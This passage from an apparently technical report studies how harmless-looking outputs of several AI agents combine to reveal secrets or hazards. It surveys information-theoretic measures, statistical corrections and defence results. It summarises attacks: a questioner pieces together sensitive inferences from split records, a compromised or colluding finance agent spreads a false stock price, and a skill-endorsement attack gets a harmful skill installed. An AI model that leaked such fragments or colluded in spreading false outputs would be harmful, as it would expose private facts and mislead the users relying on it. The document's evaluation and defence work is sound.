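| Two random shares | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.984 |
| The same attribute three times | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The aggregation uplift hardly distinguishes the attributes from the shares, because a user with a single attribute has only a 1 in 16 chance. Comparing the information in the whole with the sum of the information in the parts separates them completely. The difference also matters to anyone who inspects outputs one at a time. An inspector who could measure information perfectly would find 2 bits in each attribute, and could decide that this was too much, but would find nothing in either share.

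### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Comparing the whole with the sum also has a weakness, because repetition and synergy can cancel out. Suppose two agents both report the person's building, and each also reports one of two random shares of the job grade. Each agent's output gives 2 bits, all of them about the building. Together the outputs give 4 bits, 2 for the building and 2 for the grade. The whole equals the sum, just as it would if one agent had reported the building and the other the grade. But the two cases call for different safeguards. In the first case, hiding the building requires removing it from both outputs, while removing either share hides the grade.

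*Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, is an attempt to separate these effects. For two sources it divides the information about a target into four amounts:

- redundant information R, which each source gives on its own;
- unique information U₁, which only the first source gives;
- unique information U₂, which only the second source gives;
- synergistic information S, which the sources give jointly and neither gives alone.

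The four amounts have to agree with the ordinary mutual information:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

Subtracting the first two lines from the third gives S − R for the whole minus the sum of the parts. With the repeated building and the shared grade, R and S are both 2 bits, so the difference is zero.

Mutual information alone can't determine the four amounts because it gives only three equations. Researchers have to define one of the amounts, usually R, and can then calculate the rest. The gap between unknowns and equations grows quickly with the number of parts. Three parts give 18 amounts and 7 equations, and five give 7,579 amounts and 31 equations, based on the general formula in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025).

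### Why the definitions disagree

Williams and Beer proposed a definition of R along with the framework. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (Finn and Lizier, 2018) describes it as the minimum information that any source provides about a given value of the target, averaged over all values. Suppose one agent reports the building, another reports the shift, and the target is the combination of the two, which has 16 possible values, or 4 bits. Each agent provides 2 bits about every combination, so the minimum is always 2. The definition therefore gives 2 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 2 bits of synergy.

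This result is strange because the building and the shift are independent and neither agent repeats anything the other reports. The definition compares how much information each source provides, regardless of whether it is the same information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) criticized the definition early on and proposed a replacement. Most of the argument has concerned a smaller version with two independent coin tosses, for which Liardi and colleagues report that the original definition gives 1 bit of redundancy.

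The usual remedy is to require the *identity property*. Kolchinsky's *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) explains that this property holds when the redundancy between two sources about their joint outcome equals the mutual information between the sources, which is zero if they are independent. *On extractable shared information* (2017) names two later proposals that satisfy the property.

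| Definition | Redundant | Unique to building | Unique to shift | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Any with the identity property | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

The second row matches most people's intuition, but there is also an argument for overlap. The building and the shift each rule out 12 of the 16 combinations, and 9 of these are the same. If redundancy means excluding the same candidates, then independent sources do have some redundancy. *On extractable shared information* mentions a game-theoretic argument for a similar conclusion, but reports that a full bit is too much for the two coins in any case.

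*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a later definition, from research on privacy, that also disagrees with the second row. It measures synergy as the most information anyone could publish about the target without revealing anything about any single source. If the buildings and the shifts are each numbered from 0 to 3, one could add the two numbers and publish the remainder after dividing by four. The remainder reveals neither the building nor the shift, but it cuts the 16 combinations to 4, so this definition also gives 2 bits of synergy.

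Matthias and colleagues prove that part of the disagreement is unavoidable, because no decomposition can meet three seemingly reasonable requirements at once. Ordinary information meets all three: amounts are never negative, relabeling the target doesn't change them, and the information about a two-part target can be added up one part at a time.

A case with two independent coins shows the conflict. Ana sees the first coin and Ben sees the second, and the target consists of whether the coins match and how the first one landed. If we measure the match first, Ana and Ben share nothing, because neither alone knows anything about it. Once both learn whether the coins match, each can tell how the first coin landed, so they share 1 bit, for a total of 1 bit. In the opposite order, they share nothing about the first coin, because Ben knows nothing about it. Once both learn how it landed, Ana has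 nothing to add about whether the coins match, so they again share nothing. The total is then 0, so the amount of shared information depends on the order even though the target is the same.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 definitions and find no consensus. Riedl and Rosas reply that many of them agree in practical cases and that researchers should choose one to suit the problem. That is reasonable, but a claim of "2 bits of synergy" is then incomplete without the definition used.

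Aggregation uplift in bits avoids the problem because it needs only the mutual information of the whole and of each part. It equals the synergy S under a common rule that sets redundancy to the smaller of the two sources' mutual information, because S is then the information in the whole minus that in the better source. Riedl and Rosas warn that this rule can give unrelated sources nonzero redundancy. It also counts every gain over the best part as synergy, including the gain from two attributes that simply add up.

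### Synergy in groups of agents

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these measures to 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group's numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. A third of the groups received plain instructions. In another third, each agent had a different persona. In the last third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what other agents might do.

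Three of Riedl's tests concern information:

- The pair test measures how much synergistic information two agents' current guesses give about their next two guesses.
- The whole-group test takes the information that the group's current error gives about its next error and subtracts the sum of what each agent's guess gives.
- The triplet test takes the information that three agents' guesses give about the group's next error and subtracts what the best pair gives.

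The first two tests found synergy in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the 5% threshold on the whole-group test, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups. The triplet test is the closest to aggregation uplift, but its baseline is the best pair instead of the best part. Its result was close to zero in both persona conditions and slightly positive with plain instructions, which Riedl attributes to short-lived noise. So the same guesses can be "more than the parts" on one measure and not on another.

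The pair test can also give a positive synergy score for two agents that never influenced each other, a problem that the building and the shift make easy to see. Riedl's main analysis uses Williams and Beer's definition, with both agents' next guesses as the target. Under that definition, the score would be positive even if each agent only tended to repeat its own last guess. Riedl guards against this by comparing the results with shuffled data, including a version that keeps each agent's own pattern over time but disrupts its alignment with the others. That comparison is better evidence than the raw score. Riedl also repeated the analysis using the smaller mutual information as the redundancy, and calls this conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But with two sources, the equations imply that overestimating redundancy raises the synergy estimate too.

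Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group found the number, but groups with both did better. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl acknowledges that the study used only one task, that some tests cover only pairs, and that entropy is hard to estimate from short runs.

Drawing on this and other work, Riedl and Rosas argue more broadly that researchers should call a system's behavior emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. They say "synergy" can now refer to anything from interactions inside a neural network to a team's advantage over its members, so nobody can compare claims about it. In one of their examples, people working with an AI model improved on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they can't just have copied its answers. The model may only have reminded them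 of things they already knew, but Riedl and Rosas still count this as synergy because the knowledge appears only when the person and the model are together. That seems right for a hazard score, since a document that reminds someone of a crucial step makes that person more dangerous.

However, their criterion would be a poor test of whether a combination is safe. Under any definition with the identity property, the building and the shift have no synergy, so a report that combined them would not count as emergent, even though it would raise the user's chance of naming the person from 1/16 to 1/4. Riedl and Rosas also concede that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which target to use or how to define redundancy, and that simpler measures remain useful.

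### Impermissible information leakage

Mutual information counts everything the user learns about the hidden fact. For safety, only some of it matters. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure that counts only increased confidence in answers that the user should not have. For a question with one such answer, *impermissible information leakage* is

p_after × log (p_after ÷ p_before),

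where p_before and p_after are the observer's belief in that answer before and after seeing the material. With natural logarithms, a belief that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 gives 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. One that rises from 0.001 to 0.009 gives 0.009 × ln 9, or about 0.02.

Both beliefs have increased ninefold, so the logarithm alone would score them equally, at 2.20. Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm by the final belief because the second observer still almost certainly doesn't have the answer. But the weighted score still depends on the initial belief.

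| Belief before | Belief after | Leakage (natural units) | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 3.11 | 0.499 |

The last two rows have almost the same rise in probability, but their leakage differs by a factor of more than four. If belief is the chance of success and every success does the same harm, the two cases are about equally bad. The measure also gives odd results when material misleads the observer. A fall in belief from 0.5 to 0.25 scores −0.17, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.01 scores only −0.04.

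In the example with 64 people, one attribute raises the belief in the right person from 1/64 to 1/16. Glukhov and colleagues count only the right person, so they measure the leakage as 1/16 × 2, or 0.125 bits. Mutual information adds up the same 0.125 bits for all 16 remaining candidates, which gives 2 bits. All three attributes together leak 6 bits on both measures, so the gap between the whole and its most revealing part is 5.875 bits on Glukhov and colleagues' measure and 4 bits using mutual information.

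Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what k separate answers can leak together. Suppose that a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single answer to at most ε. Then

expected leakage of k answers ≤ kε + a term for how the answers depend on one another.

They point out that the second term is zero if every answer is a fixed function of one true value, as the building, shift and grade are. For the two random shares, each answer leaks nothing, so ε is zero and the second term has to account for all 6 bits. A limit on how much each answer leaks therefore guarantees little unless someone also knows how the answers are related.

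Even when the second term is zero, ε must be calculated carefully because it depends on what users already know. An attribute leaks 0.125 bits about the right person to a user with 64 candidates, but 2 bits to a user who has used the other two attributes to narrow the candidates to four. Glukhov and colleagues take the worst case over all the starting beliefs they want to protect against. If these include the better-informed user's, the limit for three answers is 3 × 2, or 6 bits, which is exactly what the three answers leak together. Considering only the uninformed user would give a limit of 0.375 bits and badly underestimate the danger.

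A safeguard that keeps the total information below a fixed amount must allow less per answer as the number of answers grows. Glukhov and colleagues prove that this makes the model less useful to people with legitimate questions.

### Leakage from several agents, as measured

Patil and colleagues studied agents that held different parts of a company's records, and counted correct final answers instead of bits. They used 119 artificial scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one. The attacker was always the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The agents holding the records were Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, with several kinds of defense.

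In the simplest defense, each agent reasons step by step using only its own records. With "intent modeling", which Patil and colleagues call theory of mind, each agent also estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to infer. In the joint vote, the agents see one another's exchanges with the questioner, and one objection is enough to block the answer.

| Agents' model | Defense | Sensitive inferences blocked (%) | Harmless inferences completed (%) | Both in a matched pair (%) |
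|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Intent modeling | 88.8 | 57.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Joint vote | 86.5 | 70.2 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning | 34.1 | 65.9 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Intent modeling | 96.6 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Joint vote | 89.9 | 69.7 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | Step-by-step reasoning | 70.5 | 63.6 | 44.3 |
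| GPT-5 | Intent modeling | 94.2 | 61.6 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5 | Joint vote | 88.0 | 66.3 | 57.8 |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen3-32B let the questioner complete 68.9% of the sensitive inferences and the same share of the harmless ones. For Gemini, both figures were 65.9%. These agents apparently didn't distinguish between the two kinds of inference, as one would expect if each answer looks harmless to the agent that gives it.

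Sharing information between agents may not fully explain why the joint vote did well. When Qwen3-32B agents each voted several times without seeing the others' exchanges, they blocked 97.1% of sensitive inferences and succeeded on 57.4% of matched pairs, compared with 52.9% for the joint vote. However, they completed fewer of the harmless inferences than the joint vote did.

These figures don't include an aggregation uplift. Patil and colleagues divided the records so that no agent had enough to reveal the secret, but they didn't report how often an attacker who could question only one agent would guess it. If that rate were zero, the uplift for an attacker with a correct plan would be 0.689 against undefended Qwen3-32B agents. The uplift could be lower, because an attacker might guess the secret from one agent's records and general knowledge. Qwen3-32B was also the judge in every evaluation,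 so the attacker and the judge could have made the same mistakes.

### What a real reader can extract

Mutual information and the guessing measure both assume an ideal reader with unlimited time and computing power, so they can be wrong about aggregation by almost the largest possible margin. Suppose the secret is the larger of two very long prime numbers. One agent reports their product and another reports the smaller prime. The product has only one prime factorization, so in principle it reveals the secret completely. An information measure therefore attributes all the information to the first report and gives an uplift of zero. In practice, nobody with an ordinary computer can factor a long enough product, but anyone with both reports can find the secret with one division, so the uplift for a real user is almost 1.

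The same assumption also hides the effect of assembly. Under a basic theorem of information theory, processing material cannot add mutual information about anything outside it. If an assembler works only from the contributions and adds no knowledge of its own, the finished artifact can contain no more information about the secret than the separate pieces did. Yet the imperfect solver from the automated tests named the right person 60% of the time with three separate answers and every time with the finished report. Both contain 6 bits, but the solver can use them more easily in the report.

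Measures of *usable information* replace the ideal reader with a specified kind of reader, such as a particular language model or a person with an hour and a search engine. They compare how well the best reader of that kind predicts the secret with and without the material. When these measures are applied to guesses, the imperfect solver gets log₂ (0.6 × 64), or 5.3 bits, from the three separate answers and 6 bits from the report, so assembly adds about 0.7 bits for this solver. The measures also correctly assign almost no information to the product of the two primes when the reader can't factor large numbers.

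The result depends on the choice of reader, and a better one may be found later. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that a reader trained on one model's outputs inferred private facts with an advantage over chance of 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a judge that considered only what was stated in the text. So one reader's failure to extract anything from a contribution is weak evidence that the contribution is safe.

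### What the user already knows

Every measure in this section, like a hazard score, depends on what the observer already knew. A user who knows the building has 16 candidates left. The agent that reports the building then leaks nothing, the other two still leak 2 bits each, and the whole leaks 4. The gap between the whole and the most informative part is therefore 2 bits instead of 4.

Prior knowledge can also make a part more dangerous. If a user already has one of the two random shares, the other gives them all 6 bits, so the gap falls from 6 bits to zero. Similarly, someone who already knows John's customer number could learn what he bought by asking only one agent.

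Impermissible information leakage is hard to apply when starting beliefs are very low, because small differences between them change the result substantially. If a model's belief in the right answer rises to 0.9, the leakage is 6.1 if the belief started at 0.001 and 8.2 if it started at 0.0001. Few evaluators could say which starting belief is more realistic, and the user is equally well informed at the end in both cases. The rise in probability differs far less between the two cases, at 0.899 and 0.8999.

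### Severity and practical use

The number of bits in a piece of information does not depend on what the information is about. Learning which of two drinks a colleague prefers and learning which of two addresses a protected witness lives at both provide 1 bit. Liardi and colleagues treat this independence from meaning as a principle of statistics, since relabeling the possible values should not change the result. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator therefore has to account for meaning by choosing a target that matters. Glukhov and colleagues do this by listing forbidden answers, but every answer on the list counts equally, so a mildly embarrassing fact and a lethal one would get the same score. A further problem is whether bits are comparable across domains such as privacy and chemistry.

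Knowing an answer is also different from being able to use it. Glukhov and colleagues tested their measure on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, because a fixed list of options makes it easy to measure how much probability a model gives the correct one. But the answer to a four-option question contains at most 2 bits, and the reader only has to recognize it, while someone making a working artifact also has to come up with the options.

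A person also has to choose correctly at every step. If a procedure has 20 steps and they have an independent 90% chance of choosing correctly at each, they have about a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. This assumes that they can also carry out each correctly chosen step, which hardly any of the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory could do.

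## Estimating and reporting the gap

The hazard scores in the example with 64 people are exact, but real scores come from a limited number of trials and depend partly on luck. Luck distorts the score of the most dangerous part more than the score of the whole, because evaluators usually identify that part from the same results they report.

### Why the best part looks too dangerous

Suppose an artifact has six parts, a solver given any one of them completes the task 10% of the time, and evaluators run 50 trials with each part. The standard error of each measured rate, roughly the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of six independent results is on average about 1.27 standard errors above the true rate. The evaluators should therefore expect the highest-scoring part to reach about 15%, although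 every part's true rate is 10%. If the true rate with the whole artifact is 40%, the aggregation uplift is 30 points, but the evaluators will measure about 25 on average.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies it in companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best result. That version may have won because it is better or just by chance, so its measured result tends to be too high. The error is in the same direction every time, so averaging many such studies doesn't remove it.

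The error grows with the number of parts, so the measurement understates the uplift more for a system with many agents than for one with few. By the same approximation, the highest of 20 parts would score about 18% and the highest of 100 about 21%. The error is smaller if one part is clearly more dangerous than the rest, because the others rarely score higher. It is also smaller if the solver tries every part on the same tasks, since an easy set of tasks then raises all the scores together.

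Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this error for rankings of language models. On 14 benchmarks, they find that the top score is too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, the estimate is 0.9 points, which is more than the median increase in the top score during 2025 (0.8 points).

They also give a rule for the number of tasks needed to keep the expected error below a chosen size ε:

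N ≈ (δ/ε)²,

where δ is the expected error multiplied by √N. In the example with six parts, δ is 1.27 × 0.3, or about 0.38, so keeping the error below one point takes about 1,450 trials per part. An automated solver can manage that, but a human trial can't.

### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to choose the best part using half of the trials and estimate its rate from the other half. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so with six equal parts the estimate is 10% on average. The estimate is less precise, because the standard error is 6 points with 25 trials instead of 4.2 with 50. In *cross-fitting*, evaluators also swap the halves and average the two estimates, which recovers some of the lost precision.

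However, splitting can overstate the uplift. Berman and colleagues distinguish between the true value of the selected option and that of the best option, which may differ. Splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the selected option's value, but aggregation uplift requires the best option's value. Suppose one part has a true rate of 20% and the others 10%, and the first half of the data identifies the strongest part only 60% of the time. The estimate from the second half will then average 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%, so the uplift will be 4 points too large on average.

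On average, the plain maximum therefore underestimates the uplift, while splitting overestimates it or gets it exactly right. Reporting both takes no extra effort, and a wide gap between them is a sign that we can't tell from the trials which part is the most dangerous.

A third approach estimates the error in the top score and subtracts it. For the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and found which entry came first. They recorded how far its score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks, then averaged this difference over 5,000 such draws. Multiplying the average by √(268/500) adjusts for the smaller sample. To check the method on all 14 benchmarks, they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

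The same samples show how often each entry comes first. The two models that tied for the lead on SWE-bench Verified kept first place in only 30.5% and 29.0% of samples. Evaluators of agent outputs could report how often each part ranks as the most dangerous. This matters most to a developer who plans to block only the most dangerous output and so needs to know which one it is. Calculating the uplift requires only that output's score.

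No correction is best in every situation. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the best option's value when the options were equal. Resampling did better when they differed moderately, and the uncorrected maximum was best when they differed a lot. Evaluators rarely know in advance which case applies, so they should publish the counts for every part and let readers apply a different method.

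### Intervals that allow for the choice

A report also needs to show how uncertain the uplift is. Suppose the six parts succeed 2, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 times in 50 trials each, and the whole succeeds 20 times out of 50. The measured uplift is 40% − 16%, or 24 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for this difference is 24 ± 17 points, but it assumes the evaluators picked the part with 8 successes before seeing the data.

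*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) builds on *simultaneous* intervals, which are wide enough that all of them contain their true values with 95% probability. This guarantee extends to any quantity calculated from them, even one chosen after seeing the results. The easiest way to make such intervals is to divide the 5% risk of error equally among the comparisons. With six comparisons between the whole and a part, the interval for the strongest part widens to 24 ± 23 points. The uplift is the smallest of the six differences, so its limits are the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit among the six intervals, about 1 and 47 points.

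More refined methods narrow the intervals only slightly, and running more trials would help more. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares several methods for a set of 210 intervals. Dividing the risk of error equally among them makes each interval extend 3.675 standard errors either way. Using the correlations between the results reduces this to 3.513, which makes the intervals about 4% narrower. These figures rely on the normal approximation, which is poor for a part with 2 successes in 50 trials. The paper also mentions intervals that are valid for small samples, but they are wider.

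Another method uses intervals that Hsu proposed in 1984 for the difference between one group's result and the best result among the other groups. If the first group is the whole and the others are its parts, this difference is the aggregation uplift. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025) uses these intervals to study social networks, but in the version it describes, the lower limit is zero for a group that is clearly the best. The intervals can therefore show that the whole beats every part, but they cannot give a lower limit above zero for the uplift.

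### The min test

Drug developers often have to show that a combination is better than each of its ingredients. Laska and Meisner (1989), in *Testing Whether an Identified Treatment Is Best*, analyze a procedure for this called the *min test*. It compares the combination with each ingredient separately, at the ordinary significance level, and the combination passes only if it is significantly better in every comparison. It is called the min test because only the smallest test statistic matters. *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* describes the general form, an intersection-union test, which rejects the overall hypothesis only if it rejects every component hypothesis.

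In the example, the whole scores 24 points above the strongest part, with a standard error of 8.7, so the difference is 2.8 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645 standard errors. The other five differences are all further from zero, so the whole passes.

The min test needs no correction for the number of parts. If the whole is really no better than some part, it can pass only by beating that part through luck, and the chance of this is at most 5% however many other tests there are. By the same reasoning, the smallest of the ordinary one-sided 95% lower limits for the six differences is a lower limit for the uplift. Here it is about 10 points, compared with 1 point from the simultaneous intervals. An upper limit does need the correction, because chance error in any of the six comparisons could make it too low.

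The test is often stricter than its 5% level suggests. *Testing multiple dose combinations in clinical trials* (Saha, Brannath and Bornkamp, 2019) shows that the false-positive rate reaches 5% only in the extreme case where the combination is as effective as one drug and far better than the other. If the combination and both drugs are equally effective and all the groups are the same size, the rate is about 1.2%. Laska and Meisner still prove that, under mild conditions, no better test exists among those that use the separate comparisons sensibly.

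Luck becomes a problem again when many combinations are tested. An evaluator who builds 40 artifacts and reports the two that passed the min test has shown little, because chance alone could produce two passes. Saha and colleagues address the same problem in trials that test several doses of each drug, where researchers may claim success for any combination that beats its ingredients. Dividing the allowed risk of a false positive among all the combinations solves the problem but is too cautious, so they propose two less cautious methods. One is based on the worst cases that are logically possible, and the other simulates data in which no combination works. The simulation method detects more real effects but can produce slightly too many false positives in small samples.

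### The US rule for combination drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar demand of drug companies. Its regulations, *Drugs for Human Use*, let a company combine drugs in one product when "each component makes a contribution to the claimed effects" and the dosage is safe and effective for patients who need the combination. A component may also contribute by making the main drug safer or harder to abuse. Saha and colleagues read the rule as requiring evidence that the combination is more effective than each component alone.

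With two drugs, passing the min test shows that both contribute. If A and B together beat A alone, B must be contributing, and if they beat B alone, A must be. With three or more components, passing the test no longer shows that every component contributes. Suppose that A and B both contribute and C does nothing. The three together still beat A, B and C separately, so they pass. Showing that every component contributes requires comparing the full combination with each combination that leaves one component out. Passing the min test therefore establishes a positive aggregation uplift, but not that every agent's output was necessary for the hazard.

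The FDA's draft guidance *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025) recommends a randomized trial with separate groups for the combination, each drug alone and standard care. This design closely resembles comparing a combined output with its parts and with ordinary resources. If one drug does nothing alone, three groups may be enough. The guidance cautions against replacing a group with results from elsewhere. Detailed records of comparable patients may sometimes be an acceptable substitute, but published averages should be used only to suggest hypotheses. The same caution applies to taking the best part's score from someone else's evaluation, which used a different solver and different tasks.

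The rule assumes that a combination is no better than its ingredients until the company proves otherwise. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to keep useless ingredients off the market, but it is the wrong default for safety. A test with few trials often fails to detect a real uplift, and a developer could then report that the whole was "not significantly more hazardous" than its parts. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous gap should look at the upper limit instead. In the example, the uplift could be as large as 47 points.

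### The best part overall or in each case

When an evaluation covers many tasks, "the best part" can mean the part with the highest average or the best part for each task. Suppose that with part A alone, a solver always completes the first of two tasks and never the second, and that with part B alone, it does the reverse. With both parts, it always completes both tasks. Each part's average is 50%, so the uplift over the part with the highest average is 50 points. But one part alone is enough for each task, so the uplift over the best part for each task is zero.

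Cancer researchers have met the same problem. Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient to Patient Variability*, argue that a drug combination can outperform either drug alone in a trial because some patients respond to one drug and some to the other. Doctors usually call such a combination additive or synergistic without testing whether the drugs interact. Harvard Medical School's *combination rethink* reports on this research that about a third of the trial data did not fit the explanation and may reflect real synergy. To find the best single drug for each tumor, Palmer and Sorger also examined experiments in which several animals received the same human tumor but different treatments. Survival with that drug was statistically indistinguishable from survival with the best combinations.

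The baseline for each case is the relevant one for a monitor that checks each output as it appears, because it would inspect part A in the first task and part B in the second. The overall baseline suits decisions about a whole type of output, such as whether to allow a particular tool.

Choosing the best part separately in each case makes the winner's curse much worse, because each choice rests on fewer attempts. If two parts each have a true rate of 10% and the solver makes five attempts with each, the better result averages 16.5%. With six parts, the best result averages 28%. Evaluators who use this baseline need many attempts per case, or should use some attempts to choose the part and the rest to score it.

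### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

One can report the gap as a difference (the whole's score minus the best part's), a ratio (the whole's score divided by the best part's), or an odds ratio (the whole's odds of success divided by the best part's). The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The table applies all three measures to two models from SCR-Bench, the test in which an agent received one or both of two skills, and to two of the invented examples.

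| Case | Best part (%) | Whole (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in SCR-Bench | 1.6 | 48.1 | 46.5 | 30 | 57 |
| GLM-5 in SCR-Bench | 0.7 | 26.4 | 25.7 | 38 | 51 |
| Six parts, 50 trials each | 16 | 40 | 24 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 64 people | 6.25 | 100 | 93.75 | 16 | infinite |

The ratio is higher for GLM-5 than for GPT-5.5, although the combination adds far more successes for GPT-5.5. GLM-5's ratio also depends on about five successes in 750 trials with the best part. One more success would have lowered the ratio to 33, and one fewer would have raised it to about 50. Either change would have moved the difference by about a tenth of a percentage point.

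The ratio also has a ceiling that depends on the baseline. If a part succeeds half the time, the combined output can at most double that rate, so the ratio can never be large when the part is already strong. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, but people often misread it. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, which a reader could easily take to mean that success is nine times as likely.

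The difference should be the main result, with the two rates beside it so that readers can calculate the other measures. The one good argument for the ratio is that it stays the same if real attackers succeed a tenth as often as the solver in the test, whatever material they have, while the difference shrinks to a tenth. This assumes that the same factor applies to a fragment and to a finished product, which is seldom plausible.

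### When the baseline is zero

If the most dangerous part never succeeds on its own, the ratio is undefined. One model in SCR-Bench installed the harmful skill in 0 of 401 trials without an endorsement from another skill, and in every trial with one. But zero successes don't mean that the true rate is zero. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3/n (the *rule of three*). For 401 trials, the bound is about 0.75%.

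If we take the success rate with the endorsement as exactly 100%, the ratio is therefore at least 134. The data don't show whether it is 134 or 10,000. Adding half a success and half a failure to each group, a common fix, gives a ratio of 803, but adding a different small number would have given a very different ratio. The difference between the two rates doesn't have this problem, because replacing zero with the bound changes it only from 100 percentage points to 99.25.

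The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. If the 401 requests were slight variations on 40 basic ones, and the model's result was always the same for variations of the same request, the effective number of trials would be 40, the bound would be 7.5%, and the ratio would be at least 13. A report that gives a bound should therefore also describe how similar the trials were.

### HARP and the trouble with a moving denominator

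A ratio can also fall because its denominator has risen. This happens in HARP, Rahman and colleagues' measure of how a deliberate fault spreads through a finance system with seven specialist agents. A router passes each request to the relevant specialists, such as the risk, fraud and compliance agents, and a decision engine approves or rejects the action. In each of twelve scenarios, half of the 100 requests trigger the attack.

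Two AI graders and a set of rules score how far each agent's output in the attacked run deviates from its output in the clean run. The rules compare numbers, wording, names and verdicts. HARP averages the three scores for each agent. The amplification is the sum of these averages for all agents divided by the sum for the attacked agents.

Without a defense, the average amplification is 3.91 when one specialist is compromised and 1.47 when several collude. Collusion nevertheless causes a larger system-wide deviation (1.09, compared with 0.87 for one compromised agent) and succeeds more often (in 69% of cases, compared with 58%). The amplification is lower under collusion partly because the attacked agents count in both the numerator and the denominator. If five agents each deviate by 0.2, the ratio is 5 when one of them was attacked and 1.67 when three were. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge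 that collusion starts from a large local deviation, which leaves less room for amplification.

In the first scenario, an attacker makes the financial analyst agent report a false stock price, and the researchers compare several defenses. LlamaFirewall checks each tool call before the agent makes it. IntegrityGuard, their own defense, checks each specialist's finished work against its task and the data it retrieved, and replaces suspicious output with a blocking message.

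| Defense | Attacks that succeed (%) | Deviation of attacked agent | Deviation of all agents | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 3.44 |
| LlamaFirewall | 30 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 4.38 |
| IntegrityGuard | 6 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 1.52 |

IntegrityGuard cuts the amplification by more than half, but the system-wide deviation is the same as with no defense. The ratio falls only because the attacked agent's deviation more than doubles. A likely reason is that the blocking message looks nothing like the agent's normal output, so it counts as a large deviation. IntegrityGuard does work, since far fewer attacks succeed, but the drop in amplification is not evidence of that. LlamaFirewall also stops some attacks, and amplification rises when it is used.

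If a developer changed one agent so that the most dangerous part became more dangerous, and the whole stayed as dangerous as before, the ratio of whole to most dangerous part would fall and the system would look safer. The aggregation uplift would also fall, because it too depends on the most dangerous part. A lower uplift is therefore good news only if h(whole) has gone down, or if a monitor can now catch the more dangerous part.

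HARP's amplification differs from aggregation uplift because HARP doesn't test what a user could do with the attacked agent's output alone. It also measures change instead of hazard, so a harmless refusal can score higher than a swapped account number. In the example with 64 people, no agent is compromised and nothing deviates, so the amplification would be zero divided by zero, while the aggregation uplift is 0.9375. One could measure aggregation uplift in the same finance system by scoring what each specialist's output would enable someone to do and comparing the highest score with the score for the combined result.

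### Errors from graders

A program can check whether a booking went through, but a person or a language model often has to judge how hazardous a document is. How their mistakes affect the gap depends on the kind of mistake. If a grader adds 5 points to every score, true scores of 40% and 10% become 45% and 15%, so the difference is still 30 points but the ratio falls from 4 to 3. If the grader instead halves every score, the ratio stays at 4 but the difference falls to 15 points.

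The graders in HARP disagreed considerably. In the stock price scenario without a defense, their scores for the system-wide deviation were 0.37, 0.67 and 0.61. Calculating the amplification separately for each grader gives 4.1 and 3.7 for the AI graders and 2.9 for the rules. The published figure of 3.44 comes from averaging the scores first, which hides the disagreement.

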